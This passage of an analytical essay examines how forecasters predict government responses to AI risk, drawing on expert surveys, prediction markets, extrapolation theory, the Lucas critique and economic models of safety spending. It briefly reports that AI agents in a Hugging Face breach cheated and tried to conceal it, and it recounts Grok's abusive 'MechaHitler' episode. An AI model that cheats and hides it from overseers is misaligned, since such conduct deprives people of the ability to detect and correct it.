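Trump's return to office gave forecasters a new reason for pessimism. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by the research organization RAND, which consulted 24 US experts on AI technology and policy in January and February 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers.

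The experts assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising. They found mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors least promising.

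By the final round, the experts had become more skeptical that most of the measures were feasible. They may have persuaded one another or felt pressure to agree. Trump also took office and revoked Biden's order during the study, which may have influenced them.

The political risk consultancy Eurasia Group made a more definite forecast of deregulation. *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025), published on 6 January, predicted that most governments would choose lighter regulation. In the full report, *Top Risks*, the consultancy expected the few existing safeguards to erode during 2025 and thought a comprehensive federal law unlikely. It also argued that meaningful constraints on AI would probably come only when developers ran short of data, computing power, energy or money.

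Soon after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that he was "likely to restore some of it".

| Forecast from early 2025 | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years | Open until 2030–2035 |
| Safeguards erode during 2025 | Right about Washington, partly right about Europe, wrong about California and New York |
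| No comprehensive federal AI law in 2025 | Right |
| Meaningful constraints come only from shortages | Wrong if OpenAI's pauses or the export controls count as meaningful, otherwise too vague |
| Trump restores part of Biden's order | Right if voluntary testing counts |

RAND's study also suggests that progress may depend on states and voluntary measures. This looks accurate, but it is only partly a prediction, because California and New York had already passed their laws when RAND published the study in March 2026. The export controls of June 2026 don't refute the experts, because a government can adopt a measure that experts consider unpromising.

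GZERO Media, which Eurasia Group owns, reviewed the consultancy's forecasts at the end of 2025. *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called the AI forecast the "toughest risk to evaluate" and suggested that it "may have been a bit early". Part of its reasoning was that China had pressured Trump into allowing chip exports and could manage AI's effects on its own politics. Neither point has much to do with whether governments chose lighter regulation, the part of the forecast that was most accurate in Washington.

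More precise questions are easier to score, but they can miss important events. In June 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* gave a 35% chance to new federal regulation of models like Mythos by the end of the year. Only a new law or a final rule in the government's official journal would count. Officials had just sent Anthropic a letter that made it disable two models, which would not have counted. Someone who bet against regulation will therefore probably win, even though the government restricted the most capable models that year.

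### Did forecasters just follow the latest news?

The forecasts pointed in different directions, often in line with recent events. In May 2023, when there was plenty of alarm but no federal safety requirement, the workshop expected little action. Barnett was optimistic two days after Biden's order, and the experts RAND consulted were pessimistic as Trump dismantled it. The Stimson Center was an exception, predicting a partial return to Biden's policy just after that policy ended.

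Part of the disagreement comes from different deadlines. The workshop's 15% chance of limits on computing power covered about 3.6 years, while Barnett's forecast covered more than 11. If the chance per year stayed constant, 15% by the start of 2027 would imply

1 − 0.85<sup>11.6/3.6</sup> ≈ 41%

by the start of 2035. That is much closer to Barnett's 60%, and Barnett expected the pressure for regulation to grow. The two forecasts are also about different rules. A government that would never limit computing power might still require tests for deception, so both could be right.

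Differences in wording can lead to very different forecasts on similar questions with similar deadlines. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) recorded a 35% forecast for mandatory federal safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Six months later, traders on Manifold gave an 82% chance that the US would implement testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. The second question does not specify a federal requirement, so some traders may have expected state rules to count. The two groups of forecasters also differed, and opinion may have shifted in between.

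It is also unclear how much the record influenced these forecasts. Barnett had been predicting broad AI safety regulation for more than a year before writing the essay, so the events of 2023 may only have strengthened an existing view. The same may be true of pessimists such as Nate Soares, who argued before ChatGPT existed that governments would mishandle AI.

These few forecasts can't show whether optimists or pessimists are generally more accurate. They are not independent, because many of the forecasters followed the same news and debates, and FLI helped run the workshop only weeks after its own letter made news. Hindsight also affects which forecasts seem worth examining, since anyone who knows that federal policy loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026 can find an earlier prediction of each.

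A fairer test would fix a set of questions in advance and score all of them, including the dull ones. But dull questions can make forecasters look better than they are. With 26 days left in 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a federal law regulating AI a 1% chance of passing that year. No such law passed, but by then the forecast required little understanding of how society responds to AI risk.

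## Do responses to today's systems predict responses to far more dangerous ones?

Forecasting AI policy for 2027 mostly means predicting how people will respond to systems like today's. Forecasting catastrophe also requires assumptions about how governments and developers would respond to systems far more dangerous than any they have seen. Those assumptions extrapolate beyond the conditions that the data cover.

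### How far is too far?

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng count a prediction as an extrapolation if it is for a point outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point. With one variable, the hull runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band would make around the points on a graph. Predictions outside the hull usually depend more on the researcher's choice of model than predictions inside it.

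For example, a model fitted to US data could estimate fairly precisely how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model would produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points. Its confidence interval would be wider, but the interval would be valid only if the model still held that far out, and the data give no reason to believe it would.

King and Zeng also prove that the most two models can differ depends on the distance from the center of the data. If the models give the same prediction at the center and each has a slope that never exceeds some limit, their predictions at another point can differ by at most the sum of the two limits times the distance from the center. As an illustration, if the center is a perceived risk of 2 and neither slope exceeds 2, the predictions can differ by at most (2 + 2) × 1 = 4 at a perceived risk of 3, but by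 as much as (2 + 2) × 8 = 32 at a perceived risk of 10. The proof excludes functions that jump, so a response that stays flat until some threshold and then jumps could exceed even this loose bound.

Extrapolation is easy to miss when there are several variables. King and Zeng applied the test to the standard political question of what would happen if democracies became autocracies and vice versa. Poland turning autocratic in 1990 was inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that otherwise resembled Poland. Canada turning autocratic in 1996 was outside it. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 such cases, each covering one country in one year, were inside.

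The AI record has the same problem. Suppose an observer has seen a perceived risk of 2 under a reluctant government and 6 under a willing one. Predicting the response to a perceived risk of 5 under a reluctant government would mean going outside the hull of those two cases, which is just the line between them, even though 5 lies between 2 and 6 and the observer has seen a reluctant government before. The events of 2026 enlarged the hull of the actual record by adding high perceived risk under a government that had been reluctant to regulate.

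Society responds to perceived risk, so its response to far more dangerous AI would not necessarily fall outside the range of existing evidence. If nobody noticed the danger, perceived risk might stay within the range already observed, and so might the response. Some individuals already believe that AI may well kill everyone, but no government has yet acted as if it believed this, so predicting how a government would respond at that level of perceived risk would require extrapolation.

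### Is the test too strict?

In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, Sambanis and Michaelides (2008) argue that the test raises too many false alarms. In their simulations, it often flagged extrapolation that carried no risk of bias. They blame what they call the n/k problem, in which more points fall outside the hull when there are few observations (n) for each variable (k). They would instead test whether a point could have come from the same population as the data.

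King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that researchers almost never know what that population looks like. Suppose the data contain the values 0, 1 and 3. If a researcher assumes they come from a Poisson distribution, which allows any whole number from zero up, then 200 also belongs to the population, and predicting the outcome at 200 does not count as extrapolation. King and Zeng concede that their test may be too cautious for someone who does know the population and the right model, and knows that the model still applies to the new case.

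They also defend the test's sensitivity to the number of observations and variables. When they reran the simulations, fewer observations and more variables left each data point farther from its nearest match, so the extra warnings were appropriate. Their last example is Mark Twain's joke that because the lower Mississippi had been getting 1.3 miles shorter every year, it must have been more than 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier.

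The reply is convincing for AI, since nobody knows the population from which levels of perceived risk come. But the criticism exposes a practical weakness in the test. With four periods and four variables, the hull is so thin that almost any new combination of values falls outside it, including next month's. Because the test gives the same warning about next month and about superintelligence, it is not much help in choosing between forecasts.

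King and Zeng's second measure is the average distance between the new case and an old one across all variables. The distance on each variable is divided by that variable's range in the data. If the observed levels of perceived risk are 1, 2 and 3, the range is 2. A level of 3.1 is 0.05 ranges from the nearest observation, and a level of 10 is 3.5 ranges away.

### Three curves through the same points

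Suppose, for illustration, that the response was 1, 2 and 3 when perceived risk was 1, 2 and 3. The obvious formula is R = S, but this one fits just as well:

R = S + k(S − 1)(S − 2)(S − 3)

At each of the three observed levels, one bracket is zero, so the extra term is zero for any k. At S = 10, the brackets multiply to 9 × 8 × 7 = 504, so even a tiny k matters.

| Perceived risk | k = −0.015 | k = 0 | k = 0.015 |
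|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 7 | 5.20 | 7 | 8.80 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 10 | 17.56 |

The predictions at S = 10 differ by a factor of seven, but the usual confidence interval would not show this uncertainty. A straight line passes exactly through all three points, so the interval around its prediction at S = 10 has zero width.

More observations between 1 and 3 would hardly help, because neither curve is more than 0.006 from the straight line in that range. An observation at 4 would help only if it were accurate to within a few hundredths of a point. At 7 the curves are easy to tell apart, but by then the systems might already be very dangerous.

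The data can't rule out the curve with k = −0.015, in which the response peaks when perceived risk is just under 7 and then declines. A response could decline if societies became unable to do without AI, or if people lost hope of preventing a catastrophe. A forecaster who rejects the curve because of its shape is therefore relying on a theory about how people behave.

### The Lucas critique

Even if R = S described responses to today's systems exactly, it might fail at S = 10, because the rule itself can change. This is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas.

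Lucas criticized using past statistical relationships to choose economic policy. A famous case is the Phillips curve, which linked higher inflation to lower unemployment. Governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But the relationship depended partly on what workers and companies expected. If a government tried to exploit it, people would come to expect the extra inflation and the old relationship would no longer hold.

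Lucas (*Econometric Policy Evaluation*, 1976) concluded that the standard econometric models of the time could not validly compare policies, however well they fit past data. He thought this problem only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. Someone forecasting AI policy could therefore do well every year and still have no reliable way to predict the response to much more dangerous systems.

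The same thing can happen to a response function. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of restraint is worth S to a government, and that restraint of R costs it cR²/2 in total. The next bit of restraint then costs cR per point, so the government keeps adding restraint until cR equals S:

R = S/c

If c is 1, the responses at perceived risks of 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3, as before, and the response at S = 10 is 10. If companies and hospitals come to rely on AI and c rises to 4, the response at S = 10 falls to 2.5. If governments instead build good tools for pausing AI and c falls to 0.5, the response rises to 20. These responses differ only because of how hard it is to restrain AI, since the government is equally concerned about danger in each case.

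Other developers may also adapt by disclosing less, after seeing the subpoenas and lawsuits that followed OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Perceived risk would then fall further below actual risk than before, and a rule estimated from the earlier record would be misleading.

The critique shows only that a rule can change. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring down inflation, which gave economists a chance to look for the effect Lucas had described. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that the policy change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. The policy change clearly did affect the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Forecasters therefore need specific reasons to expect the response to AI to change.

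### What could make the response stronger or weaker?

More capable AI could do harm that nobody can overlook, which would strengthen the response. The Hugging Face breach is evidence for this, since it set off several investigations and contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some training. But more capable AI could also be better at hiding what it does. The breach is also evidence for that, because the agents tried to conceal their cheating.

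AI's growing economic role could also make governments either more or less likely to restrict it. As AI affects more jobs and electricity bills, more voters have a reason to want limits on it. The 2026 midterm campaign offers some evidence of this, although many of the complaints were about data centers rather than catastrophe. But restrictions also do more damage to an economy that depends on AI. Dependence would explain why the US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models so quickly in June 2026, but this is weak evidence because officials gave a different reason.

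Powerful people might demand action once they feel personally threatened, as the essay comparing AI to war with a rival power predicts. The closest evidence is the federal order of June 2026, much of which deals with the government's own computer security. But officials were protecting their institutions from hackers, not responding to a threat to their own lives.

The evidence for industry power is stronger. The venture capitalist David Sacks reportedly helped delay the June order, and Alex Bores has criticized OpenAI for lobbying against mandatory audits. But the industry doesn't always win, and its companies don't always agree. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in late 2025, and Anthropic supported California's.

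Finally, AI may advance faster than legislatures can act. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (cited in Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). If a government takes five years on average to respond, as in the earlier virus research example, its chance of acting within that time is 1 − e<sup>−1.5/5</sup>, or about 26%.

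The EU's delays and the lack of a federal law after the Hugging Face breach are good evidence that lawmaking is slow. The White House and the Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026, but executive action is easy to undo.

All seven reasons are plausible, and most have at least some support from the past two years. Barnett's prediction that rules will tighten as AI becomes more capable holds only if visible harm and public pressure outweigh concealment, dependence, lobbying and delay. The evidence so far shows that each of these forces can exist, but it all comes from fairly low levels of danger, so it can't show which would grow fastest.

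### Would a richer society choose more safety?

King and Zeng argue that searching for a better-fitting model this far from the data is futile unless the researcher also has better data, a better theory or a different question. Economists offer a theory. They start from what people want, which may be more stable than what governments do, and work out which response would serve it best. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a common result of such models, in which a society that keeps getting richer eventually accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

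Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how this could happen. In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner chooses the share x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, is

δ = constant × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

Here α and β are positive, so the hazard rises with technology and falls when people give up consumption. The model also assumes that β is greater than both α and 1, so a society could become safer without consuming less than before if it used all the gains from new technology for safety.

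Safety becomes more attractive as people get richer because they have more to lose if civilization ends, and because giving up a given share of their consumption reduces their well-being less. In one of the paper's simulations, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C<sup>−1.5</sup>, where C is consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption costs 0.01C dollars, so the loss of well-being is proportional to C × C<sup>−1.5</sup>, or C<sup>−0.5</sup>. When consumption quadruples, giving up 1% reduces well-being by half as much.

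The hazard therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around the middle of this century. In the long run, it falls by 0.4% a year. Potential consumption then grows by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% because people give up a rising share of it for safety. In this simulation, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today.

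The planner in this simulation sacrifices nothing for safety until the hazard peaks. Someone who estimated a response function from those first hundred years would find a slope of zero and predict that the planner would never respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this abrupt start may be unappealing and explain how a small change to the model would remove it. Still, the simulation shows that a planner whose preferences never change can respond strongly later without showing any sign of this in the early record.

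The model is much less useful for explaining the record since 2022. At 2% growth, people become about 8% richer in four years, which makes a 1% sacrifice hurt only about 4% less. That small change can't explain why federal policy loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026. Wealth would matter more if AI made the economy grow very quickly, but then the money for safety would arrive at the same time as the danger.

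The model also assumes that a single planner makes the best possible choice, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner list as a caveat. Carl Shulman made a related objection to an earlier version of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion. Countries may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Racing between AI developers raises the same problem.

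According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier version made consumption the source of the danger, when technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which they believe meets this criticism.

In two other papers, Growiec and Prettner give reasons why a greater danger might not lead to more safety spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they warn that if AI's values become fixed before people realize the danger, people may underestimate it and take no precautions. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), they argue that acknowledging extinction risk can make people more impatient and so reduce their incentive to prevent it. For example, if people discount the future by 2% a year, a benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.02 = 50 today.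 If they also expect an 8% chance of extinction every year, it is worth only 1/0.10 = 10. Surviving this year's danger is less valuable to people who expect to die in a later one. If this effect were strong enough, the response could fall as perceived risk rose, as it does on the curve with k = −0.015.

### What the value of life implies

The economist Charles Jones asks more directly how much it would be worth paying to reduce the danger. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If AI poses such a risk over the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

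Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for s, the share of GDP that a society should spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the best level of spending is about 1.8% of GDP. With more detailed assumptions, it is 15.8%. Across 10 million simulations with different values, it averages 8.1%, even though Jones gives no weight to future generations.

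But in a third of those simulations, the right amount to spend is zero. Under the main assumptions, the first dollar spent on safety is worth roughly three dollars. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would be worth 60 cents, and a society that valued its survival just as highly should spend nothing.

Nobody knows how effective spending on safety would be. Gan studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. In the paper's scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. So even if we knew how much people want safety, we wouldn't know how much restraint a government could deliver.

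### Why the best response is a poor forecast

COVID-19 allows a rough comparison between what people would be willing to pay and what they actually gave up. Jones cites an earlier model in which society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. That is seven times the loss in the United States, which gave up about 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity.

The real gap was probably smaller. The 28% in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) is a share of one year's consumption, not of GDP. Americans consume about $56,000 per person a year, out of a GDP of about $85,000 per person, so 28% of consumption is about 18% of GDP. The estimate also assumed the virus would kill 0.44% of people, while Jones puts the eventual figure at around 0.3%. Scaling the 18% down in proportion gives about 13% of GDP, still roughly three times what the country gave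 up.

The comparison shows that a calculation of what people should be willing to pay can be several times higher than what they end up paying. It does not prove that the United States did too little, because the modeled figure is the most that people would pay to avoid all the deaths, while the 4% prevented only some of them. Jones acknowledges that the comparison with AI has many limitations. The pandemic was relatively short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

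For AI the gap looks much larger. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But it would have to be thousands of times too low to close the gap. Shulman and Thornley conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

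Jones attributes part of the problem to the prisoner's dilemma between AI companies, each of which may also stay in the race because it thinks it is safer than the others.

A forecaster could try to correct for this by assuming that society does a fixed fraction of what would be best. The COVID figures suggest a fraction between one seventh and one third. Applying that range to Jones's 15.8% gives about 2% to 5% of GDP, far more than anyone spends on AI safety today, so the fraction for AI is evidently much lower at present. It might rise as the danger becomes clearer or fall as competition intensifies, and neither the pandemic nor the AI record so far includes a case that would show which.

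## How should a forecaster use such thin evidence?

A forecaster who can't estimate the response function from the record alone still has to assume one. They can use Bayes' rule to combine a few ambiguous observations with what they believed beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster expects each extra point of perceived risk to add about 1 point of response, with a standard deviation of 1. An analysis of the AI record then gives an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 2. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation or standard error), so the prior has a weight of 1 and the new estimate a weight of 1/4:

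updated mean = (1 × 1 + 1/4 × 3) / (1 + 1/4) = 1.4

updated standard deviation = 1 / √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 0.89

The estimate was three times what the forecaster expected, but the forecaster's belief moves only a fifth of the way toward it, and the uncertainty falls by about a tenth. The starting point still matters more than the data. Two people who began at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, would end at 0.6 and 2.2.

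Even this small update is too large, because a standard error covers only random noise. Suppose confounders such as politics and novelty add an error to the estimate with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the estimate is then 2² + 3² = 13 instead of 4, so the updated mean is 1.14 and the standard deviation is 0.96. If a longer record removed all the noise, the confounding would remain, and the update would still give a mean of only 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.95.

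The choice of model adds more uncertainty. Model A attributes the federal retreat of 2025 to politics, and Model B attributes it to fading novelty. Both fit their three periods exactly, so neither shows any error, but the slope is 2 in Model A and 1/3 in Model B. A forecaster who finds them equally plausible would estimate a mean slope of 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.83, which is nearly as uncertain as the prior in the first example.

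### Report a range and its assumptions

At a perceived risk of 10, under the same president and with no novelty, Model A predicts a response of 14 and Model B predicts 4. A forecaster should report the range from 4 to 14, because reporting only the average, 9, would hide the disagreement.

That range also depends on assumptions. Adding w times Model A's prediction to 1 − w times Model B's gives another model that fits all three periods, even if w is negative or greater than 1, so without further assumptions the predictions have no upper or lower limit. They run from 4 to 14 if novelty never weakens the response and the new president never strengthens it. If the president might have strengthened it, but greater danger never weakens it, they run from 2 to 14. Publishing the assumptions lets readers who reject one of them work out a different range.

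Policymakers can use a range without choosing a number inside it. Gan requires the regulator's promises to hold at every level of safety productivity that the regulator can't rule out. One way to do this is to have a lab first devote all its computing power to safety research, and then develop AI along the path it would have followed at full speed. In Gan's scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the regulator prepares for the lowest productivity at which one version of this plan works. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the scenario's main estimate, it could keep the same promises and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better evidence would therefore reduce customers' losses a lot, even if it didn't change the goal.

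*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reaches a similar result for a technology that society can't undo. A regulator can learn about its dangers by developing it, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. The paper proves that a speed limit adjusted as evidence arrives still works however the developer learns about the danger. It leaves open where the limit should be and who should set it.

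### Make a separate forecast for each scenario

A single probability of a strong response depends on both what will happen and how governments will react to it. The table separates these two questions, using illustrative probabilities that a government imposes binding limits on frontier AI training by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Response from a willing government | Response from a reluctant government | US federal evidence so far |
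|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Incident that kills nobody | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2026, under a reluctant government |
| AI disaster | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |

If the two kinds of government are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 22%. Almost a third of that comes from the disaster row, for which there is no direct evidence. If disaster and gradual progress each had a probability of 0.3, the total would rise to 34%, even though governments would be no more responsive. A forecaster of catastrophe should not treat that rise as good news, because the extra responses would come after many people had died.

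The table also shows where two forecasters disagree, even if both arrive at 22%. One might think disasters are unlikely and governments responsive, while the other thinks the reverse. They would draw very different conclusions from the next accident.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that events don't affect who governs. If a disaster would help a willing government win power, the forecaster should estimate the chance of each combination directly.

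### Decide beforehand what would count as evidence

Forecasters can easily find a reason why an event supports what they already believed. Writing down before the event how they would update on it makes this harder.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that society would respond strongly to far more dangerous AI. The forecaster thinks Congress has a 40% chance of requiring tests and approval for frontier models in 2027 if society would respond strongly, and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. If Congress does require them, the forecaster's probability of a strong response would rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, and if it doesn't, that probability would fall to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%.

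The updated estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the starting figure of 50%. The forecaster gives the law a 25% chance of passing, and 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. Someone who plans to become more optimistic if the law passes must therefore plan to become less optimistic if it fails.

A forecaster who plans ahead also has to consider confounders before knowing the result. If a Democratic Congress would have a 30% chance of passing the law even in a weakly responsive society, passage would raise the estimate only to 57%. The forecaster should also define exactly what counts, including whether export controls on particular models do.

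Governments can plan in the same way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends that any plan for pacing AI specify the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It favors preparing early partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

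### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither for AI extinction, so their estimates are only guesses. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for AI extinction by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

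A good track record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second might overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

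They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they couldn't reasonably reject, and that a guess doesn't provide one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, calls for a stronger justification when a measure anticipates harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The export controls imposed the following month did all three.

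In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson replies that governments have long regulated risks they couldn't quantify, including pandemics and climate change. When a technology might cause a catastrophe, Tokson favors a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk in parts by asking how likely people are to build extremely capable AI, to lose control of it and to die as a result. Each part has some precedent, such as the species humans have driven extinct.

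Regulation has a worst case too, so maximin may not settle whether to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting who can build powerful AI might increase the danger by concentrating the technology in a few places. If both acting and waiting could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and policymakers still have to ask which is more likely to end that way.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI differs from other risks only in degree. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree about nuclear war, with the middle half of their forecasts putting the chance before 2050 between 16% and 40%. The essay compares dismissing AI risk as speculative to dismissing COVID-19 in early 2020 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread worldwide. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger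 were absent. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to be confident that restricting AI would make it worse.

### How far does the objection apply to the response?

The probability of an adequate response is only one part of the probability of catastrophe, and in some ways it is easier to estimate. Governments have responded to many other hazards, although those cases form a poor reference class. Forecasters also disagree about middling probabilities rather than tiny ones, so telling them apart doesn't require a hundred million forecasts. If one forecaster gives a strong response a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, three independent cases that all produced strong responses would favor the first by 64 to 1.

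But the three cases don't exist for AI disasters, or for systems far more dangerous than today's. Forecasters can build a track record on next year's bills and executive orders, but it would be some evidence of how well they understand politics and little evidence of how well they can predict the response to a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weak for forecasts of ordinary AI policy and strong for those that matter most to estimates of catastrophe.

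Even so, a forecast has to account for society's response. In the first example, changing only this input moved the risk from 0.04 to 0.16, and ignoring it would mean assuming no response at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make assumptions about it too. In their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect that a robot that broke traffic laws or tried to steal while running an errand would face "immediate shutdown and redesign." The AI Futures Project's reply cites a less reassuring case from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abusive posts. Grok was offline only briefly, and millions of people went on using it. One incident can't settle how companies and users respond to dangerous AI, but the arguments in both essays depend on that response.

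*Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* argues that decision-makers only sometimes need to know the probability. Suppose a measure would remove a quarter of the risk. If the risk is between 0.04 and 0.16, the measure removes between 0.01 and 0.04. If people consider its cost as bad as a risk of 0.005, it is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so the decision doesn't require a precise estimate. If they consider its cost as bad as a risk of 0.02, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.08, so the estimate of society's response matters.

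Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to this. They favor policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong, and they want governments to reduce the uncertainty by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and includes the prospect of self-improving AI among the subjects that need better evidence. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a guess about society's response can't justify a very costly policy by itself. Such a guess can still show which assumptions the case for that policy depends on.

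### A proposal to regulate by forecast

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed a law that would tie AI regulation to forecasts. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) would have a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab's current or planned work continued. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in frontier development. Work could resume once the forecast probability of disaster if it resumed had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

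The aim is to act before a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, since by then it may be too late. Abaluck writes that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but doesn't set a general threshold.

Each forecast would need terms as exact as those of a betting contract. Abaluck gives the example of forecasting whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The incident would count only if access to GPT-7 contributed substantially.

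Nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past disasters. Abaluck would first test the systems on more frequent events, such as model releases and small security failures, and compare them with the best human forecasters. In the analysis published with the proposal, the best AI models roughly matched the median member of the public but not the best human forecasters. Success on frequent events would be useful evidence, but it would not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about rare ones.

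AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a similar rule that relies on human judgment. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates at, for example, 1% a month per company. With three companies at the cap, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 30% (1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup>). The group admits this is an enormous risk but estimates that a takeoff without the rule would be much more dangerous.

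When assessors disagree, one estimate could determine whether a company may continue. If two assessors estimated a monthly risk of 0.03% and a third estimated 3%, their simple average would be 1.02%, just over the cap. The choice of assessors and their weights would then matter more than what the company did. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies would lobby the assessors, and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

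### When the forecast triggers the response

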